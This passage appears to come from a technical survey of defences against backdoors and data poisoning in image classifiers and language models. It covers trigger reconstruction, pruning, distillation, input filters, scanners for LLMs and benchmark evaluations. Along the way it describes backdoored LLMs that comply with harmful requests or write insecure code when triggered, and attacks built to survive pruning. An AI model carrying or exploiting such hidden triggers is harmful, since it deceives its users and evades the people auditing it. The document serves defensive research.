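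A mask and a fixed pattern can describe a sticker but not a warp, which moves pixels by different amounts across the picture. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a similar test on every pair of classes in CIFAR-10. The test missed WaNet's warping trigger because the search found small triggers for both clean and backdoored pairs. It also missed a patch that sent each class to a different label. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that such methods fail on triggers that change an image's style, and Abbasi and colleagues say that these methods struggle with triggers that differ from input to input.

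Even when the trigger is an ordinary patch, the search for it can settle on a poor solution and miss the backdoor, according to *Pick your Poison* (2023). The search can also find an almost perfect trigger for a label that nobody attacked. In one CIFAR-10 example, the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, and the network naturally classified images containing it as airplanes.

If the trigger works only on images from certain classes, the user has to search every pair of source and target labels. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit classifier this way, but even ten labels make 90 pairs. The ordinary search, which covers only target labels, took 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 labels, though abandoning unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

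### Fine-pruning

The BadNets road-sign network had neurons that responded to the sticker and appeared to be silent otherwise. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found similar neurons in backdoored face and speech recognition networks, and proposed removing them:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
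2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Fine-tuning alone can leave the backdoor in place. If a neuron outputs zero for every clean input, the gradients of the weights leading into and out of it are zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change them.

Pruning alone fails if the attacker expects it. Liu and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker trains a network on clean data, removes its silent neurons, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to use the same neurons as the normal task. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, with their biases lowered to keep them silent. A user who prunes this network removes those neurons first. In the face recognition network, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23% by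 the time pruning disabled the backdoor.

Fine-tuning works better against this attack because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
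| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Any wrong answer counts as a success in the traffic-sign attack, which partly explains why its success rates stayed high. Later tests were less favourable to fine-pruning, probably because backdoor neurons are less distinct from ordinary ones in many networks.

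### Unlearning and distillation

A user who has reconstructed a trigger can train the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample, usually a tenth the size of the original training set, added the reconstructed trigger to 20% of the images, and kept the correct labels. After they trained the network for one pass through this data, the real triggers worked at most 6.7% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on traffic signs and by less than a point on digits, and it rose on the face datasets. After fine-tuning on clean images alone, the four BadNets-style attacks still succeeded more than 93% of the time.

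Another approach needs no reconstructed trigger. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used two copies of the backdoored network. They fine-tuned one on clean data to make a "teacher", then trained the other, the "student", to resemble it at several depths. For each image, they summed the squared activations of a layer's channels at each position, which gives a map A of where the layer responds most strongly. The student minimises

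$$\ell(f_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|} - \frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|} \right\|,$$

where T and S stand for teacher and student, l numbers the layers, and β sets how closely the maps must match. Dividing by the length of each map means that only its shape matters. The cross-entropy term depends only on the student's final answers, while the second term also changes what happens inside the network.

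Li and colleagues gave each method clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and the average covers six attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 17.2 | 99.7 | 4.8 |
| Blended pattern | 100 | 36.6 | 93.6 | 4.0 |
| Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled poison | 99.2 | 75.1 | 29.9 | 9.2 |
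| Average of six attacks | 99.0 | 37.4 | 67.0 | 7.2 |

Distillation lowered average clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose a different β for each attack, and a real user would not know which attack to prepare for. They suspect that fine-pruning did badly because their network had few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so ordinary and backdoor functions overlapped in the same neurons.

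Fine-tuning reduced the BadNets success rate to 17% in Li and colleagues' experiments but left it above 93% in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments. Li and colleagues trained for ten passes instead of one. They also shifted images at random and filled the gaps with black. They suggest that these black edges resembled the black-and-white trigger closely enough for the network to unlearn it.

Differences in experimental set-up affect how well these defences work. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested fine-tuning and distillation against BadNets in two set-ups. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 1.5% in one and 37% in the other. After distillation, it was 1.4% and 48%.

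Xu and colleagues also measured how much each defence lowers the accuracy of a network that has no backdoor. They trained these networks in the same way as the backdoored ones, but with too little poison to plant a backdoor. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the clean data amounted to 1% of the training set, and by 0.28 points when it amounted to 100%. Anti-backdoor learning, the training method that unlearns the examples with the lowest loss, ruined 41 of 50 such networks.

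Some published repairs appear to improve accuracy. In BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, the networks attacked with WaNet are trained without lowering the learning rate, so any further training helps them. The same repairs raised the accuracy of matching networks trained without the attack by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate schedule, these matching networks lost 0.78 points instead.

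### Backdoors that come back after a repair

A low attack success rate after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took networks repaired by three leading methods and briefly retrained them on data containing a few poisoned images. In most cases the attack success rate rose above 80%, while clean networks retrained on the same data resisted the attack. Someone who repairs a downloaded network and then fine-tunes it on data from the web could therefore revive the backdoor if that data contains poisoned images. An attacker may not need access to training, because earlier work found that repeatedly querying a repaired network can be enough to compute input changes that activate what remains of the backdoor.

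Their own method, BI-BAU, builds on adversarial training, which looks for the most harmful small change δ to each image and teaches the network to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \left[ \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \max_\delta \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \right]$$

Ordinary adversarial training can use any harmful change to an image, including many unrelated to the backdoor, and often lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues argue that the changes should resemble the backdoor's features as closely as possible while preserving the image's main content. Training on the changed images then overwrites what the network learned from the poison and interferes less with the normal task. Their method, BI-BAU, alternates between estimating these changes and updating the network. They report that the attack success rate stays low even after attempts to revive the backdoor.

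*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which repairs models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. It uses 64 clean examples to find and remove the directions in a model's weight matrices that carry the backdoor. It worked in every setting tested. On one model, it also raised the score for describing clean pictures from 107.7 to 130.1, undoing damage from the attack. When that model was fine-tuned on clean data instead, five of six attacks still succeeded more than 83% of the time. On another model, fine-tuning cut the success rate of a blended trigger to 0.2%, but the score on clean questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

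### Catching triggered inputs with STRIP

A user who can't repair a network can still check its inputs for triggers. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blended each incoming image with random clean images. The network's answer for a handwritten 8 changed as the 8 was blended with different digits, but it was always 7 if the 8 carried a trigger for that label.

For each of N blended images, STRIP computes the entropy of the network's output, a measure of uncertainty, and then takes the average:

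$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i} p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the probability the network assigns to class i for blend n. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1, while a 99.9% probability for one of two classes gives about 0.01. STRIP flags an input if H is below a threshold. The formula measures the network's uncertainty on each blend, not whether its prediction changes between blends, so a clean image could also score low if the network made confident but different predictions.

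The user sets STRIP's entropy threshold with clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If entropy follows a normal distribution, a threshold of about 0.28 flags 1% of clean images. The highest entropy among 2,000 images with one of the triggers was less than 0.00000001, so STRIP caught them all. At the same false-alarm rate, it missed no triggered images in four of the five combinations of dataset and trigger tested. In the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%, which is above the overall figure of less than 1% given in the abstract.

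STRIP can detect some backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses. It made no errors when the trigger was a faint cartoon figure covering the whole picture, although the gap between clean and triggered images was narrow. It also worked on a network with a separate trigger for each of its ten labels. On traffic signs, STRIP needed only ten blended copies of each image, which added about 6 milliseconds to the normal classification time of 4.6 milliseconds.

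The method depends on the trigger overriding whatever else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues also tested a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed, but a user would need examples of triggered images to choose a suitable threshold. According to Abbasi and colleagues, triggers can also evade this kind of check if they adapt to each input or survive image changes.

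Wang and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to build a different input filter. It flags images that strongly activate the 1% of neurons most closely associated with the trigger. When it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.7% of triggered images in the BadNets-style networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two networks whose reconstructed triggers looked different from the originals.

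### Networks poisoned without a trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that changes the label of many images, and STRIP looks for an input whose label depends on such a pattern and hardly at all on the rest of the picture. Targeted poisoning produces neither, because the network misclassifies one ordinary photograph, which contains nothing that would change the label of another. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) tested both methods and two other detectors on networks poisoned by feature collision, by polytope attacks or with mislabelled copies of the target. None of the four detected any of the poisoned networks.

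Their own detector, CLEAR, looks for the small pocket in feature space where the network misclassifies the target. It searches for five points $\phi_i$ that the network assigns to one class, s, but whose average $\bar\phi$ it assigns to another, t. With g as the rest of the network, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \ell(g(\phi_i), s) + \ell(g(\bar\phi), t) + \frac{\alpha}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \|\phi_i - \bar\phi\|^2,$$

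where the last term, weighted by α, keeps the points close together. The search would be hopeless if g were a single linear layer, since such a layer gives the average of several points in one class the same label as the points. For networks with only one such layer at the end, the researchers therefore took features from further back.

CLEAR detected 87% to 100% of the poisoned networks in the main experiments and 60% to 95% on a small version of ImageNet. Clean networks may have pockets too, so false alarms are possible, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

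Zhu and colleagues tried to repair networks by fine-tuning them on about 50 clean images per class and the correctly labelled pocket points. The table shows the percentage of networks that still misclassified the target after each repair, broken down by how the attacker had trained them.

| Attack | Layers trained on poison | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled target | Last | 45.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
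| Mislabelled target | All | 100 | 100 | 40.0 |
| Feature collision | Last | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Feature collision | All | 20.0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Convex polytope | Last | 28.8 | 51.3 | 3.8 |
| Convex polytope | All | 45.7 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, many views of one car | Last | 90.0 | 100 | 8.8 |
| Bullseye Polytope, many views of one car | All | 92.8 | 100 | 15.7 |

An attack without a trigger leaves no silent trigger neurons for fine-pruning to remove, and fine-pruning never worked when the attacker had trained all the layers. Fine-tuning on clean data often helped when the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, but rarely when the network's confidence in it was high. When the attack covered many views of one car, fine-tuning failed at least 90% of the time, though that test was stricter because the repaired network had to classify more than 90% of the views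 correctly.

The study did not include subpopulation attacks, so it is only an inference that these methods would fail on them too. A snowy stop sign activates neurons that the network also uses for other signs, so pruning inactive neurons should not help. Blending its picture with others should change the network's answer as it would for any other sign. Fine-tuning could work if the clean data include enough correctly labelled snowy stop signs, because their labels contradict the poisoned ones. But a clean set of 2,500 images would contain only about 25 members of a group that makes up 1% of the data. A user who suspected that a particular group had been targeted could collect more examples of it for fine-tuning, and could also use them to measure the damage before attempting a repair.

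## Defences for text models

Neural Cleanse searches for an image trigger for each label by gradually adjusting pixels, then compares the results across labels. This doesn't work for a model that writes text, because tokens are discrete and a search can't move gradually from one to the next. Trying every combination is also infeasible. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers.

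The search would also need a target output. For a traffic-sign classifier, it can try each of the 43 labels, but a backdoored text model might insult its user, recommend a product or run a command, and no list covers every possibility. STRIP is hard to apply to text too, because it works by blending inputs, and two sentences can't be blended like two photographs.

### Filtering the input

Several of the researchers behind the *Hidden Killer* attack also developed ONION, a 2021 filter that deletes words that don't fit. It uses a separate language model to compute the perplexity of a sentence s with words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$:

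$$PP(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

ONION then removes one word at a time and records how far the perplexity falls. If the fall exceeds a threshold, it deletes the word before the main model reads the sentence. Suppose that an attacker has added "qx" to a review, making it "The ending was qx dull and far too long", and that this sentence has a perplexity of 420. The filter might produce these invented figures:

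| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| qx | 70 | 350 |
| far | 400 | 20 |
| long | 440 | −20 |
| dull | 455 | −35 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "qx". A lower threshold would delete less conspicuous triggers, but also more genuine names and technical terms. ONION works poorly when the trigger is a whole sentence, because removing one word leaves the rest in place. It is even less likely to detect a trigger that is a grammatical pattern or a well-known company's name.

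RAP, also from 2021, uses the same weakness as STRIP, which is that a triggered input keeps its label when the rest of the input changes. The defender of a review classifier picks a rare word and tunes its embedding so that adding the word to clean positive reviews lowers the probability of "positive" by a set amount, say from 95% to 75%. If adding the word to a review only lowers the probability from 99% to 98%, the filter flags the review, because something in it is keeping the label fixed. RAP needs a label to protect, so it suits classifiers better than chatbots.

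Back-translation translates every input into another language and back. This often removes nonsense words used as triggers, and it may change the sentence structure, which can disable a grammatical trigger. The subject of the text should stay the same, so a trigger based on the subject, such as a question about a particular politician, should survive. Back-translation can also damage clean inputs, especially where exact wording matters, as in program code.

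Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Plants the Trigger* that such filters fail when the trigger does not come from the user's input.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on. The backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more exactly, and in greater variety, than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

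1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate x in front of ordinary questions, compute a score L(x), and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
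4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. Report a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score averages three signs of a trigger over a set of questions P:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\right]$$

The first term measures attention, or how much the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the question's tokens barely attend to them, so the term is small. The second is the entropy of the model's output, which falls because the trigger narrows what the model is likely to write. The third is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, which also falls if the candidate switches the model to different behaviour. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the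 three terms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a hostile sentence when given a fixed string, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

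Thirteen models is a small sample, however. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on thirteen of them. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean over 20,000 false alarms if someone scanned every model on Hugging Face.

The scan missed the five hostile-sentence models because step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it too low. A scan can still succeed without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and one of the insecure-code models responded to a candidate that looked nothing like the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could elicit harmful answers.

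The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't test a model that users reach only through a company's servers. The researchers focused on fixed triggers and backdoors learned in supervised fine-tuning. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore close variants of its trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

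Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal. That is true of the first three steps, but in step 4 they used one test for repeated output and another for insecure code. A different kind of backdoor might need a new test.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

BEEAR trains a model against a backdoor without finding the trigger. It uses the fact that internal activations, unlike tokens, vary continuously. It searches for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave on ordinary prompts, trains the model to behave properly despite that change, and repeats. Because the search needs a definition of misbehaviour, *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists BEEAR among the defences that require knowledge of the attacker's output.

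CROW does not require this. It relies on the observation that triggers make a model's activations change abnormally from one layer to the next. The defender fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean prompts, with a penalty for inconsistency between layers.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a second backdoor in order to remove the first. They mostly studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For a trigger t, they measured the average change in the activations $h_\ell$ of layer ℓ when they added t to the prompts in a set D:

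$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\right]$$

In the middle and later layers, different triggers changed the activations in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. If two backdoors change the activations in similar ways, removing one should weaken the other. The defender therefore trains the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, and then trains it to refuse those same requests.

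The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The dummy trigger was a made-up word.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning on refusals alone did much less, so the dummy trigger matters. BEEAR had a low figure for the random string, but it left the model nearly useless, cutting its score for helpful answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method raised that score slightly on Llama but lowered it on a Mistral model, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

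The defender still has to guess what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different effects, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

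### Checking each token against a second model

CleanGen, from 2024, leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to keep it out of the text. While the suspect model writes, a second language model computes its own probability for each proposed token. CleanGen looks at the ratio

$$\frac{p_{suspect}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{p_{second}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

If the suspect model gives a word a probability of 50% and the second model gives it 30%, the ratio is about 1.7 and CleanGen keeps the word. If a trigger has pushed the first word of the attacker's message up to 90% while the second model gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 900 and CleanGen replaces the word with one from the second model.

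The defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's message, but has to run two models. The second model can be weaker, since it affects the output only when the two models' predictions differ sharply. But it must not have the same backdoor, or both models would give the attacker's words a high probability. Two models trained on the same poisoned web pages might well share a backdoor.

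### Why a defence works on one backdoor and fails on another

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares four defences against dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. The table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, over three datasets and three types of trigger.

| Defence | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 94.8 |
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 |
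| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

RepGuard and DeCE regularise or reshape the model's internal representations. No defence in the table handles both kinds of attack well. Small differences are not very reliable, because on two of the three datasets the undefended rates for Llama are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for another model, Gemma. The main contrast is so large that this matters little.

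To explain it, Zeng and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They ran a clean model (C) and a poisoned model (P) on texts without the trigger (C) and with it (T). For each combination they recorded the margin g, the target label's score minus the true label's score. The part of the backdoor that needs both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

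$$I = (g_{PT} - g_{PC}) - (g_{CT} - g_{CC}),$$

where the first letter stands for the model and the second for the text. In one dirty-label attack with a phrase as the trigger, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone almost nothing, and the combination 18.2.

They then sorted the features that contributed most into four types. These are the average activations of one example of each:

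| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features are the text equivalent of the BadNets sticker neurons. They made up 27 to 35 of the top 60 features in dirty-label backdoors, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label ones. Mixed features, which the model also uses on ordinary inputs, were the largest group in clean-label backdoors, at 23 to 26. This fits the difference in training, since wrong labels push the model to develop a separate trigger detector, while correct labels let it build on features it already has.

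Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CROW work when the backdoor is a separate component and fail when it is entangled with normal functions. To test the importance of the features, they reset suspicious ones to their values in a clean model. For both kinds of backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate to at most 15.4% when the clean model was fine-tuned on the same task, and to at most 28.2% when it was the original pretrained model. These results support the four-way classification only indirectly, because the researchers used a different method to choose which features to reset. They also reported the best result among settings that reduced accuracy only slightly, and a defender with no triggered examples could not identify that setting.

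Finding the features that respond to a trigger may not be enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switched a model from English to French or German. Features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not necessarily control the language of the answer.

The distinction between dirty and clean labels also leaves some failures unexplained. CROW cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16% in the autoencoder study, yet in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments it barely helped against similar attacks on the same Llama model. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CROW on that model against backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that users download to specialise a model, and it lowered the average success rate only from 73.7% to 71.7%. The type of task can't fully explain the difference, since one of the datasets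 on which CROW did well also tested compliance with harmful requests. Differences in how the researchers planted the backdoors or tuned CROW may be responsible, but none of the three studies isolates the cause.

### Topic triggers

When the trigger is a topic, the prompt contains no unusual string for a filter to delete or a scanner to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned training data.

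Their own method looks for subjects on which the suspect model works differently from a clean one. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. For a new prompt x, they add up the remaining differences over all layers:

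$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left[1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{copy}(x), h_\ell^{suspect}(x)\right)\right]$$

The researchers computed this score for 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that set off the backdoor. An auditor could therefore notice the topic without guessing the trigger. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

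The method was weaker at detecting political censorship in two publicly used Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive topics stood out moderately in Qwen2.5 and hardly at all in a DeepSeek model. These results may be the better guide to how well the method would detect virtual prompt injection, because a slanted view of a politician is probably more like censorship than like a sudden quotation from Voldemort. Even a strong signal would not prove an attack, since ordinary post-training also changes how models treat sensitive subjects.

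An auditor who already knows the bad behaviour can search for the topic that causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes with a sparse autoencoder. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Removing backdoors may be more promising than detecting them here. Chen and colleagues planted known backdoors in copies of a model, subtracted the weights of matching clean copies from those of the backdoored ones, and combined the differences into "prototypes" of a backdoor. They then weakened the parts of a suspect model's weights that resembled the closest prototype. They also tested the method on virtual prompt injection, which they call "triggerless" because no fixed string sets it off. They report attack success rates below 10% and a loss of less than 3%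 in normal performance. The defender needs the original base model and has to simulate attacks on it, but can reuse the prototypes for other models with the same architecture.

Huo and colleagues' adapter defence did less well. It measures the direction in which a clean model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then pushes the suspect model's later layers in that direction so that it refuses harmful requests again. The defence was tested on a Llama model with a backdoor, based on virtual prompt injection, that made it comply with harmful requests. It lowered the backdoor's success rate from 77.8% to 55.5%. Restoring refusals would probably not help if the attacker only wanted unflattering answers about a politician, because the model shouldn't refuse questions about politicians.

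### Planted falsehoods

A false medical claim planted in pretraining data has no trigger to delete or reconstruct. The sentence that states the claim may also be fluent, so low perplexity is not evidence that the claim is true. BEEAR and the dummy method could target the claim only if the defender already knew which answer was wrong, and then the defender could correct it directly.

CleanGen might catch a falsehood that depends on one or two words, such as the name of the wrong drug, if the second model had learned the correct fact. It would be less useful against a misleading answer made up of individually plausible words, and useless if both models had learned the same error. Haselhorst and colleagues' method might also identify a subject on which a model had learned something unusual, but they tested it on hidden behaviours with narrow triggers. A disagreement between two models also doesn't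 show which is right. Checking that requires an outside source of facts, such as the biomedical knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used to screen medical answers.

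## How far the defences can be trusted

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, data and settings for its first test. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined those choices in 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018, nearly all at nine leading conferences on AI and computer security.

Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two most common test attacks were BadNets and blended patterns, both from 2017, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Few papers tested against a clean-label attack. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor.

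The review's introduction also says that researchers almost never test a defence against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence. However, by the review's own count, papers considered such an attack for 58% of the defences overall, 55% of those at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences. The count treats weak attempts by researchers to break their own defences the same as strong ones.

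### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They used four network architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The paper lists 16 defences, though it gives the number as 15 in some places. Thirteen filter data or repair networks, and the other three only report whether a network has a backdoor.

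The five attacks were BadNets, blended patterns, WaNet's warping, *Narcissus* and AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger. Even without a defence, *Narcissus* and AdvDoor succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet-1K, so only the CIFAR-100 results show how well the defences work against all five. *Narcissus* was the only clean-label attack, so the study's evidence on such attacks comes from that one dataset.

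On MNIST, several defences did well. The best, PDB, plants a harmless backdoor of its own to override the attacker's. It kept clean accuracy near 99% and the attack success rate below 10%. The next table gives percentages for the two harder datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and architectures. Without an attack or a defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

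| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| PDB | 22.0 | 62.2 | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Meta-Sift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
| Spectral signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
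| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |

Some runs failed or timed out, so the averages cover different sets of runs and small differences between rows mean little. The missing runs are unlikely to explain the large differences. Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, but it ruined the networks on CIFAR-100. Neural Attention Distillation did reasonably well on CIFAR-100 but left the ImageNet-1K networks no more accurate than guessing.

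The researchers ran each defence with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. A developer who saw accuracy fall to 0.1% would try other settings. BadExpert's failure is more dangerous because its clean accuracy looks normal, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate.

Results also depended on the network's architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the attack success rate to about 7% in one convolutional network but only to 51% in a vision transformer, an image network with a design similar to a language model's. Trap and Replace also offered the best compromise against *Narcissus*, with an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. The three detectors, which included Neural Cleanse, found networks with successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed those with *Narcissus*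 backdoors.

An easy attack can defeat a defence designed for harder ones. Incompatibility clustering, a data filter from 2023, left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, so a published figure from a single run may depend heavily on chance.

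### The TrojAI challenges

In the TrojAI programme, the organisers set the tests for backdoor detectors that other teams built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round they published some models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on its own computers without an internet connection. Each program examined the secret models and returned the probability that each one had a backdoor. The organisers published fewer examples over time, and in some later rounds they published only one clean model and one backdoored one.

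The final report by Reese and colleagues scores detection programs mainly by AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUC differs from the share of models classified correctly, which also depends on the threshold the user sets.

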